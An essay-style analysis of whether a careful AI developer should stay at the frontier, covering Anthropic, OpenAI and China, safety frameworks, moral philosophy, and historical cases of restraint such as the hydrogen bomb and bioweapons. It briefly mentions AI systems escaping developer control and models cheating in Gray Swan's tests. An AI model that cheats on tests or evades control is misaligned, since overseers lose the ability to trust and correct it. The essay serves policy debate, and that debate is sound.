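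The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic refused because of its concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It lost the contract, but it could refuse its government in public and stay in business, which a Chinese company would find much harder. Still, the demand came from an elected government, and the Pentagon could turn to other companies. This advantage of democracy is real, but it depends on courts, elections and competing companies that a decisive lead in AI might weaken.

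### A misaligned AI serves nobody's values

If a developer loses control of its AI, its intentions stop mattering. The two charges against a rival therefore partly compete with each other. Let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the chances that the careful developer and the rival lose control, and $V_c$ and $V_r$ the value of the outcome if each keeps it. The cost of a handover is then

$$(1-p_c)V_c-(1-p_r)V_r=(p_r-p_c)V_c+(1-p_r)(V_c-V_r)$$

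On the right-hand side, $(p_r-p_c)V_c$ is the loss from the rival's carelessness and $(1-p_r)(V_c-V_r)$ is the loss from its worse values. In the original worked example, where $p_c=0.2$, $p_r=0.4$, $V_c=100$ and $V_r=60$, the handover causes a loss of 44 points, 20 from carelessness and 24 from worse values.

If the rival is so careless that it has a 90% chance of losing control, its carelessness accounts for 70 points of the loss and its values for only 4. If both developers have a 90% chance of losing control, the handover loses only 4 points in total, and it hardly matters who is in front. People who think AI will be fairly easy to control therefore have the most reason to care about Beijing's values.

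Amodei makes both charges against Chinese projects in a sentence that Bauschard quotes. He wrote that they "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and would threaten democracies even if they avoided those risks. Bauschard objects that Amodei treats AI as liable to escape human control when he discusses safety, but as an obedient instrument of the state when he discusses China. That is a little unfair, since the sentence allows for both outcomes. Amodei's claim that US companies are "carefully preventing" the risks is weaker, because METR found a month later that Anthropic's own risk was low mostly for reasons other than careful prevention.

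### Is China racing for the same goal?

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September because China would catch up, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". The Chinese foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay by calling such talk "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Neither remark reveals much about what China is trying to build.

Chinese policy emphasises using AI widely. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI+" plan that aims for uptake of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027. Anthropic reads this plan, and Beijing's interest in robots, as an effort to build near-frontier AI into the economy and the state. It warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. That worry is reasonable, but it also implies that having the most advanced models would not by itself decide the competition,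 and that the United States could still compete on adoption if it paused training new models.

Some Chinese companies have the same goal as their American rivals. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the company was working towards artificial superintelligence. Beijing has also put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. So China most likely has companies that want to build superintelligence but are short of chips, and a government more interested in factories and administration. It would keep advancing during an American pause, but it would probably not put all its resources into overtaking the United States unless its leaders came to believe what Trump told reporters.

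### Does a developer's care survive once it leads?

A careful company's lead is worth protecting only if the company stays careful. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause alone if their models came close to a danger limit, and that some now make a pause depend on competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that this voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with a lasting one. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the graders for the institute's index, said companies were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

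Companies usually defend dropping a pledge with the handover argument, saying that stopping alone would only help someone worse. Each company that drops a pledge for this reason becomes a little more like the rival it fears and gives the others the same excuse. This reduces the difference in care between developers that the argument relies on.

Few people inside these companies have the formal power to resist this. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and the index's reviewers could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release without the executives' consent. Anthropic has made some sacrifices under pressure. It turned down the Pentagon, and in September it promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of permanent access its own employees have, without waiting for rivals to do the same. Neither step required it to develop models more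 slowly.

Anthropic itself expects a developer's care to depend on how far ahead it is. It argues that if Chinese models catch up, American companies will feel pressure to release models without proper safety work. The same reasoning applies among American companies, where the lead has usually changed within weeks or months, so the leading company has almost no room to slow down. OpenAI held the top score on Epoch AI's index for most of the first half of 2026, and its safety grade fell from C+ to C.

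## Does a careful developer reduce risk by staying in front?

A careful developer that loses the lead gives up only what the lead was helping it achieve. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's founding idea was to make everyone's models safer, so that the overall risk would be lower than if the company didn't exist. It would develop safety methods that others could adopt, set an example that competitors would have to match, and publish analyses of risk that would help society oversee AI. A leader also has some time before competitors catch up, which it can use to make its models safe.

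A company might be able to do much of this from third place, a few months behind the leader. If so, it could slow down a little and let another company lead without giving up much.

### Research on the strongest models

Even if safety researchers need to work with very capable models, as Anthropic argued in 2023, they don't always have to build them. Anyone with enough chips can study the best open-weight models, which are only months behind the frontier. METR doesn't build frontier models, but its staff have investigated both Anthropic and OpenAI from the inside.

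Only a developer can change how it trains a frontier model and see whether the result is safer. It has to be near the front to do this, but not necessarily first. Anthropic did its early safety work while OpenAI's GPT-4 was ahead of anything Anthropic had released.

Being first would matter more if AI research sped up sharply, because researchers at a company two months behind would then be studying a much weaker system. Being first also helps with defence. Amodei expects well-made AI to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. If a careful company is first to have a model that finds software flaws, even by a few weeks, its partners can repair some of those flaws before attackers have a model as good.

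### The race to the top

Amodei uses *race to the top* to mean the influence that a successful, careful company has on its rivals. He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

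This is believable, since AI companies compete hard for researchers, but it comes from the man who runs the company. The same mechanism also has a drawback, because if people who care about safety gather at one company, its rivals have fewer of them on staff to argue for caution.

Safety frameworks are a better test because outsiders can count them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that eleven other companies had published one by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Eight of the twelve frameworks gave conditions under which the company would halt development.

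Anthropic can't take all the credit for those eleven. METR had proposed the idea earlier in 2023, and governments also asked for frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write them. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). So at most two companies followed Anthropic's example before the summit, and nine published afterwards. The summit might have asked for something weaker if no company had shown that a framework was practical, but government pressure was probably a major reason the nine published. But METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that still hadn't published a framework, including Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

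The copies were also shallow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. If companies were competing hard to match one another's best practices, Anthropic and most of the others would be much closer to 54%. Anthropic scored 75% on having an executive responsible for risk, for instance, while three others scored 25% and the remaining eight scored zero.

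Stelling and colleagues graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation, and that several measured their own risk relative to their competitors'. Such a clause lets a company relax its standards whenever its rivals do, so competitors can also lower each other's standards.

Companies copy a safety method most readily when it also makes a better product. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and others published a way of training AI from human feedback, in which people compare a system's outputs and the system is trained to produce the kind they prefer. The method became a standard part of making chatbots because it made models more useful as well as better behaved. Critics say that by making models more useful, it also contributed to the AI race.

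The newest case looks more favourable to Amodei. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let in outside evaluators, and the White House then advocated similar steps across the industry. In mid-November, about two months after Anthropic's promise, OpenAI announced that four outside groups would work inside the company, although here too a government was pushing.

None of this shows that a company must be first to have influence. The best-known success of the race to the top is the framework Anthropic published in 2023, when it was behind because no other model yet matched GPT-4. Amodei accepts that a company can influence others from behind, though less powerfully.

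### Influence on governments and time in hand

Anthropic's example has had some effect on the law. Stelling and colleagues write that the European Union's code of practice for AI asks companies for a safety framework, and that California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It is still unclear what counts as a violation. Both date from 2025, when Anthropic never held the top score on Epoch AI's index.

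But a company with influence can also use it against regulation. In 2024, Anthropic lobbied to remove a provision of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, that would have let the state act before harm occurred. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals for pacing all benefit Anthropic, since they would require its competitors to do the testing and auditing it already does. That benefit is a reason to check the proposals, though a careful company that wanted its practices to spread would ask for the same requirements.

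A call to slow down is probably more persuasive when it comes from the leading company. A company that is behind would gain if everyone slowed, so others can dismiss its advice as self-interest. The leader would be risking its lead, unless the rules kept it in first place.

Time to spare is the only benefit that requires a company to be ahead, and leads among American companies have mostly lasted weeks or months. Amodei says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Those choices reduced risk only if the company or someone else used the time well.

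The American lead over China is longer, and a short pause by Anthropic alone probably would not end it. A company that wants the United States to stay ahead of China therefore has little reason to insist on being first itself.

### Speeding up the whole field

Amodei concedes that there is a "real tension" in his strategy, because a company in front can do more to raise other developers' standards but also accelerates the field. Critics in the AI safety community think the acceleration has outweighed everything else.

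The critics' case begins before Anthropic existed. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020 he, Jared Kaplan and other future founders of Anthropic published a paper on scaling laws, the regular pattern by which language models improve as they grow. The critics argue that every competitor learned from this paper what to do next. Google had invented the design behind these models, yet it treated them as an emergency only after ChatGPT came out. One critic guesses that a product like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years earlier because OpenAI existed.

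The same people then founded a second company, Anthropic. At least two early investors believed after talking with Amodei that Anthropic would not push the frontier of capabilities. Some employees have since said that this was the strategy at the time but never a commitment. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus and said that the model advanced the frontier.

One reply is that somebody else would have done it. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who also funds AI safety work, has said that its founders would easily have raised the money elsewhere. That is a good defence of an investor, since money was easy to replace in 2021, but a weaker defence of the founders, because few other people had built a model like GPT-3.

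Other defenders argue that if everyone who fears AI refuses to build it, the people who do build it will care less about the danger, and the world will gain only a small delay. Another argument, from *hardware overhang*, was that if developers hold back while chips get cheaper and more plentiful, someone could later use all those chips at once and cause a sudden jump in AI capability, so steady progress now might be safer. Critics answer that a reckless company could make the same arguments.

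The objection is stronger against what these researchers did in 2020 than against Anthropic's existence today. Few organisations were trying to build very large language models then, so losing one would have slowed the field much more than it would now, with three frontier companies in America and several more close behind in China.

But a leader's speed still matters, because followers copy its work. *If ‘bad guys’ don't pause, do you?* (Remmelt, 2026) sets out the reasoning of a company that thinks of itself as the good one. Two premises in that reasoning are that rivals will learn from the company and catch up faster, and that everyone dies if anyone builds a sufficiently unsafe system. If both are true, a safe model from the leader doesn't save anyone by itself. The leader would also have to stop its rivals from building an unsafe one, get them to use its methods, or defend everyone against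 the result.

The earlier example, in which a follower partly copies the leader, shows the trade-off. Suppose the follower starts 4 units behind, and models become dangerous 36 units above the leader's present level. If the leader advances by 1 unit a month, it reaches that level in 36 months and the follower reaches it in 40. If the leader speeds up to 1.2 units a month to protect its position, it reaches that level in 30 months, and the follower, which now has more to copy, reaches it in about 36.

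The careful developer has increased its lead at the dangerous level from four months to six, but the dangerous models arrive six months sooner from the leader and four months sooner from the follower. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if the leader uses its two extra months unusually well. Governments and outside safety researchers lose time either way.

### "If I do not, someone worse will"

People in many lines of work defend what they do by pointing to who would do it otherwise. The standard philosophical example is Bernard Williams's, from Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973). George, a chemist in poor health with small children, cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If George refuses, the job will go to a chemist who has no such scruples and would pursue the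 research more zealously. The other chemist's zeal alarms the colleague, which is partly why he is offering George the job.

A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results alone, will tell George to accept. The laboratory will exist either way, but if he accepts, his family will be better off and the weapons will probably come more slowly. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives the example of a charity doctor who would save ten lives a week, when her replacement would save nine. By taking the job, she saves only one additional life a week. By the same reasoning, an engineer at an oil company makes people worse off only if more carbon dioxide enters the air than if her replacement had taken the job.

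Careful AI developers reason in a similar way to George, but he fills a post that somebody else would fill if he refused, while the founders of a new AI company add a laboratory and replace nobody. Replaceability is therefore a better argument for a researcher who accepts a job at Anthropic than it was for the people who started the company.

George is also useful because he would work slowly. The older chemist wants him in the post to keep the zealot out. But a developer that wants to stay in front has to work at least as fast as the rival it fears. The closest parallel to George would be a company that took up talent, chips and customers and then held the technology back, but that company would soon lose its lead.

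Williams thought that George would be wrong to accept, even though he granted the consequentialist's account of the results. Under consequentialism, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so George's decision depends on the plans of a man he has never met. He could refuse if the rival chemist were less keen, but as it is, he has to give up a conviction he may have built his life around and treat it as one satisfaction to weigh against others. Williams saw this as an attack on a person's *integrity*, meaning acting from one's own commitments.

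Likewise, if a developer takes its standard from its competitors, the more reckless they are, the more dangerous the work it may do with a clear conscience. In another of Williams's examples, an army captain who is about to shoot twenty prisoners offers to spare nineteen if a visitor called Jim will shoot one. Williams says the captain would be lying if Jim refused and he replied, "you leave me with no alternative". Competitors put a company under pressure, but its own people still decide to train the next model.

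Even Williams allowed that enough lives can outweigh integrity, since he thought that Jim should probably shoot. A developer that believes it is preventing human extinction will say that its case is closer to Jim's. But the developer is guessing about its rivals and about whether its own work will save anyone, whereas Jim knows what will happen to the prisoners if he refuses.

### Glover on refusing

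Jonathan Glover took the opposite side in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Glover, 2003, in Polish translation). He thought that someone who refuses a job on principle, knowing that a worse person will take it, may be keeping his own conscience clear while others suffer for it. But he also saw that the excuse that someone else will do it anyway would justify working as a hired killer or running a gas chamber, since somebody will always be willing to do those jobs.

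His answer was to count all the consequences, including those the excuse leaves out. A scientist who turns down weapons research can do something useful instead. Refusing publicly makes the field a little less respectable among his colleagues and lets him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts and secretly works as slowly as he can, he has to live with constant deceit, which may spread to the rest of his life.

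Williams dismissed effects of this kind in George's case because George is an obscure chemist and nobody would follow his example. But Amodei and Altman are well known, and when the head of a leading AI company decides to build something, or not to, investors, governments and thousands of researchers notice.

Glover also described *spirals*, in which each person's choice affects what others do next, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. A new frontier company can start a spiral by giving its rivals another reason to hurry, as OpenAI and later Anthropic may have done.

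A small contribution to a race can also do real harm. In Glover's example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a plate of a hundred beans. If every bandit takes one bean from each plate, no villager could notice the harm done by any one bandit, yet the whole village goes hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. By the same reasoning, a company that speeds up AI by a few per cent is responsible for that contribution even if the others would race anyway.

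This leaves the consequentialist with the factual question of whether people face more danger with the careful developer in the race or without it. MacAskill would add that some work, such as guarding a concentration camp, is too bad to take on even when doing it would have better consequences overall. People who think frontier AI is likely to kill everyone may put developing it in that class, while those who expect large benefits and a modest risk will see it as more like working for the oil company.

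### Every developer can believe it is the careful one

Glover considered the worry that his view would have terrible results if everybody held it. As Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains, people would rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour with specious arguments that their actions make no difference. Glover replied that a moral view can be correct even if it would be better for few people to know about it. AI developers can't use that reply, because they make their argument in public and their competitors make the same argument.

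If three companies each believe that they are the most careful, at least two are wrong. Among people who consider founding an AI company, those who overrate their own caution are also more likely to go ahead. Karpf, who thinks Amodei is sincere, points out that nobody can read Amodei's essay neutrally. Readers who already see him as "the good AI guy" find responsible leadership in it, while others find a sales pitch.

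How much it matters if a careful developer underestimates its own risk depends on the rival. In the earlier worked example, building now is worth 80 to the careful developer, and a handover to a similar company is worth 75. An underestimate of just five percentage points would remove the case for staying in front, and nobody can measure the risk that closely. A handover to the original careless rival is worth only 36, so the developer could be wrong by up to 44 points before losing its case. Being more careful is therefore a fairly safe reason to stay ahead of a much worse competitor, but a poor reason to stay ahead of a similar one.

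A developer can help make its claim more than self-serving by letting outsiders judge it and publish what they find. Karpf doubts that this will work unless the government compels it. He notes that bank supervisors sit inside banks because the law requires it, and predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the staff around them will eventually apply for jobs there. METR's sharply critical October review, from its first months at Anthropic, gives some reason for hope. But Anthropic can still require narrow redactions in what its evaluators publish, and it could end the arrangement.

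A careful developer can also say in advance what would make it stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can check such a promise only if they know what evidence would lead the company to stop. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining a limit on acceptable risk, often because the companies used words like "severe" with no way to measure them.

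A developer's sacrifices are better evidence of care than its statements, provided a careless company would not have made them too. Turning down a contract may please employees and customers enough to make up for the lost revenue. A delay that lets a competitor take business is harder to explain as marketing, and so is support for a law that would restrict the company more than its rivals.

A developer that only wanted the most careful company to lead would accept second place behind a more careful one. OpenAI's best model cheated less often than Anthropic's in Gray Swan's tests. One set of tests doesn't justify giving up the race for first place, but Anthropic could say which results, across how many tests, would persuade it to do so.

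## What happened when a leader held back?

Companies and governments have held back before while they were ahead, or close to it. In AI, they have nearly always restrained *release* or *use*. Companies have kept finished models from the public or refused customers' terms, but went on training new models. A pause would restrain *development*, which is much rarer. The 14-day waits that Anthropic announced in November 2026 do restrain development, but they are too short and too recent to have had visible results. The longer examples of restrained development come from weapons programmes.

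### Two chatbots in 2022

Google had a conversational model called LaMDA before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but did not let the public use it. In December, employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed its chance. According to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, chief executive Sundar Pichai and the head of AI, Jeff Dean, answered that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk". The company worried that the system would give plausible but wrong answers.

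Safety was probably not the only motive. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* describes a Wall Street Journal report that executives also feared for Google's search advertising business, worth more than $200 billion. The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Pichai still gave the more flattering explanation that Google had chosen to wait because its chatbots were not yet reliable enough.

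ChatGPT's success set off a "code red" inside Google. On 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, Pichai announced a rival called Bard, built on LaMDA. Fortune (2023) reported that Bard would go to "trusted testers" first and to the public within weeks. The hurried debut damaged the reputation Google had been trying to protect. By March 2025, 28 months after ChatGPT came out, Google had the top score on Epoch AI's index.

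Google regained its position, but it took more than two years and gave up some of its caution in the process. It also had advantages few companies have: it never stopped its research, it designed its own chips, and it could pay for both with advertising revenue.

Anthropic held back a chatbot in the same year, for reasons closer to the handover argument. It finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic*, a profile for Time magazine, that Amodei kept testing it internally because he did not want to trigger a race to build bigger and more dangerous systems. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway.

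According to Perrigo, the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes Amodei calling it "very commercially expensive" in a podcast interview. NDTV reports that in the same interview he described Anthropic's advantage as a "one-time overhang", since only a couple of other companies could then see how powerful these models were. He had told Perrigo in 2024 that he suspected he had done the right thing, "but it's not totally clear-cut".

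Anthropic postponed the race by a few months at most, and it recovered fairly quickly. It released Claude in March 2023, and a year later Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable publicly available model. By then the company had raised more than $7 billion and grown to about 500 people. Its restraint may have helped the company, because many people in AI safety took it as a sign that Amodei meant what he said about the dangers.

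Both cases support the first premise, since OpenAI carried on regardless. They are much weaker evidence for the third. The two companies permanently lost the chance to launch the first popular chatbot, but both later built models as good as anyone's.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not plan to make it generally available. The model could find flaws in software and write *exploits*, the programs that use a flaw to break in, better than all but the most skilled people. It had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, that would use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic expected other developers, some of them perhaps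 less committed to safety, to reach the same level before long, and it wanted defenders to have a head start.

How long that head start lasted depends on the test. One test from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, and that model also succeeded in 3 of 10. But by then AISI had received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before.

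| Date in 2026 | Rival model | Its result | Anthropic's result on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 full attacks on AISI's network | 3 of 10 (early Mythos Preview), 6 of 10 (newer version) |
| 22 June | OpenAI's updated GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% on CyberGym | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
| 14 August | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 84.5% on CyberGym | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |

The CyberGym scores reported in Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) and *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) make the rivals look closer than they were. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that the best models were already near the maximum score. Epoch instead combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks. On that measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead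 of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. OpenAI was therefore roughly four months of ordinary progress behind.

Chinese developers were further back. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in the test by UK AISI and CAISI, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). GLM-5.3 came closer in August, but Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put it level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, which would be January or February, before Mythos Preview.

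Defenders used the time, but they found flaws much faster than they could fix them. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in six weeks. Maintainers of open-source software had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Epoch AI doubts that the results were due entirely to the model, Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software.

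Anthropic lost little by waiting. It kept improving the model and released a public version, Fable 5, on 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the safeguard that made the release possible, in which a weaker model answers risky requests about hacking or biology. Anthropic said Fable 5 beat its competitors' models on every benchmark.

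A week or so later, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using the new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States, and Anthropic could not restore global access for two weeks, as Fortune (2026) reported. During those two weeks, OpenAI updated its own hacking model and announced wider partnerships in Europe, Asia and elsewhere. This is the clearest case of a rival gaining during a pause by Anthropic, but the government had imposed the pause.

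Rivals also copied some of the restraint. In May, OpenAI offered the least restricted version of its model only to vetted defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). In August, Z.ai, which the Future of Life Institute had given a D-, delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and let selected security partners use the model first. Two weeks is short when repairs take months, but a developer often cited as less cautious chose to wait when it had a dangerous model, which is some evidence for Amodei's race to the top.

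However, withholding a model doesn't keep its capabilities secret. To warn defenders, Anthropic had to describe what Mythos Preview could do, and in doing so it showed every rival what was possible. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who responded to the model by writing that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun.

### The Pentagon contract

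In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude because it was concerned about surveillance and autonomous weapons. The contract was worth $200 million. On 27 February the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries.

A rival stepped in the same night, when Altman announced that OpenAI would supply AI to the military's classified networks, according to The Republic. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that he had begun talks with the Pentagon a day after its head, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* noted that OpenAI would not tell reporters whether it was replacing Anthropic's work. On 5 March, The Washington Times (2026) reported that the military was still using Claude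 in the war against Iran.

It isn't obvious that the work went to someone less careful. Altman had publicly supported the limits Anthropic wanted and urged the Pentagon not to punish the company. He said OpenAI's contract let it keep control of its own safety measures and have its staff involved. Outsiders can't easily check how much those terms restrain the military. But if they are as strong as he said, Anthropic's refusal may have helped OpenAI get them, because the Pentagon had just lost one supplier over the same issue.

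According to figures in Fortune (2026), the lost contract was worth barely 1% of the $18 billion or more that Anthropic expected to earn in 2026. The label was more dangerous because it could scare off other companies that work for the military. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reported Amodei's announcement that Anthropic would challenge the label in court. By June Anthropic was working with the government again to deploy Mythos 5, and by September Karpf thought it was winning the race. Anthropic lost a customer by refusing, but there is no sign that it lost its place at the frontier. Unlike a company that stopped training, it still had the money, staff and chips to train its next model.

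### The hydrogen bomb

The nearest historical parallel to the handover argument is the debate over the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, almost four years earlier than the CIA had thought most likely. Some American physicists wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful.

In October, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. Six of the eight who attended wrote that the United States should never build such a bomb and could set an example by holding back. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge. The majority argued that if the Soviet Union built the weapon anyway, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough to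 retaliate.

President Truman decided on 31 January 1950 to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, recalled that Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could do it and, when they said yes, replied that there was no choice. The United States tested its first true hydrogen device on 1 November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that got part of its energy from fusion, and in November 1955 it tested one comparable in design to the American device.

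Truman did not hold back, so nobody knows what would have happened if he had. Soviet scientists would almost certainly have continued. Andrei Sakharov, who had joined their programme in 1948, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. His account is good evidence for the first premise.

But the delay might not have mattered much. The American programme took 33 months from Truman's decision to the first test. If the United States had waited until the Soviet test of August 1953 and then taken as long, it would have had a hydrogen bomb in about May 1956, six months after the Soviet Union. By then it would also have had well over a thousand atomic bombs. Herbert York, a weapons scientist who later directed the Livermore laboratory, compared the alternatives in *The Advisors* (1976) and concluded that the United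 States could have followed Oppenheimer's advice without serious danger.

York's argument depends on two facts about nuclear weapons. The United States could see the Soviet tests, so it would have known when to restart, and it had another weapon that could deter an attack in the meantime. A state that paused AI development might still be able to deter an attack, as long as its nuclear deterrent worked, but it could not count on knowing when to restart, because a rival can train a model without anyone outside noticing.

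### The pause in nuclear tests

In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a treaty, but they had no inspections and no binding agreement. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, and promised to give notice first. France, which had not joined the pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

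The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists in July 1961 that they would start testing again. The Soviet Union announced the decision publicly on 30 August and held the first test two days later. In about two months it carried out more than fifty tests, including a 50-megaton blast that is still the largest nuclear explosion ever.

The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks, but needed almost eight months to start a new series in the atmosphere. President Kennedy explained part of the delay in a speech on 2 March 1962. The Soviet government could prepare in secret while it negotiated, he argued, but a free country couldn't keep its best scientists working on an experiment that might never take place. A company that paused AI training would have the same trouble keeping its researchers, especially if they could easily join a competitor.

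Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer "an uninspected moratorium". He accepted that the Soviet Union had learned a good deal from its tests, but said that in total military strength his country "would not trade places with any nation on earth". The United States had kept its overall lead despite a pause of almost three years that the Soviet Union ended by surprise. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground.

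### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and committed the United States to destroying its stocks and doing only defensive research, whatever other countries did. Of the cases here, this is the purest example of unilateral restraint in development, and a rival fully exploited it.

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and at about the same time it began a huge secret expansion of its own programme, partly under cover of a civilian organisation, Biopreparat. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas document the expansion in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). The programme eventually involved tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin,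 admitted the truth only in 1992.

American restraint did not persuade the Soviet leadership. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were lying and had kept their own programme. The convention had no inspections that could have shown otherwise.

The United States lost its lead in germ warfare for about twenty years, never tried to get it back, and suffered no military harm as a result. Nixon's advisers had concluded that germs were unreliable weapons that added little to a nuclear arsenal, and that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly help poorer countries, so the United States was giving up something it could do without. Anthropic could say the same about a Pentagon contract, but hardly about its most capable models, which it needs for research, revenue and defence.

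The Soviet programme harmed the people of Sverdlovsk, and an American programme would not have protected them. A less careful rival can cause a disaster whether or not the careful party keeps up with it.

### The German bomb

The United States began the Manhattan Project to beat Germany to the atomic bomb, but Germany was making little effort to build one. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might develop such a weapon. The fear was reasonable, since German scientists had discovered nuclear fission the previous December. But in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would not arrive in time to affect the war, and handed the work back to civilian researchers. That December, Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. German physicists were still trying to produce one in the spring of 1945.

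In late November 1944, a scientific intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg that showed the Allies how far behind Germany was in developing an atomic bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the mission's scientific work, recalled in *Alsos* (1947) telling an officer with relief that the United States would not need to use its own bomb. The officer replied that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it.

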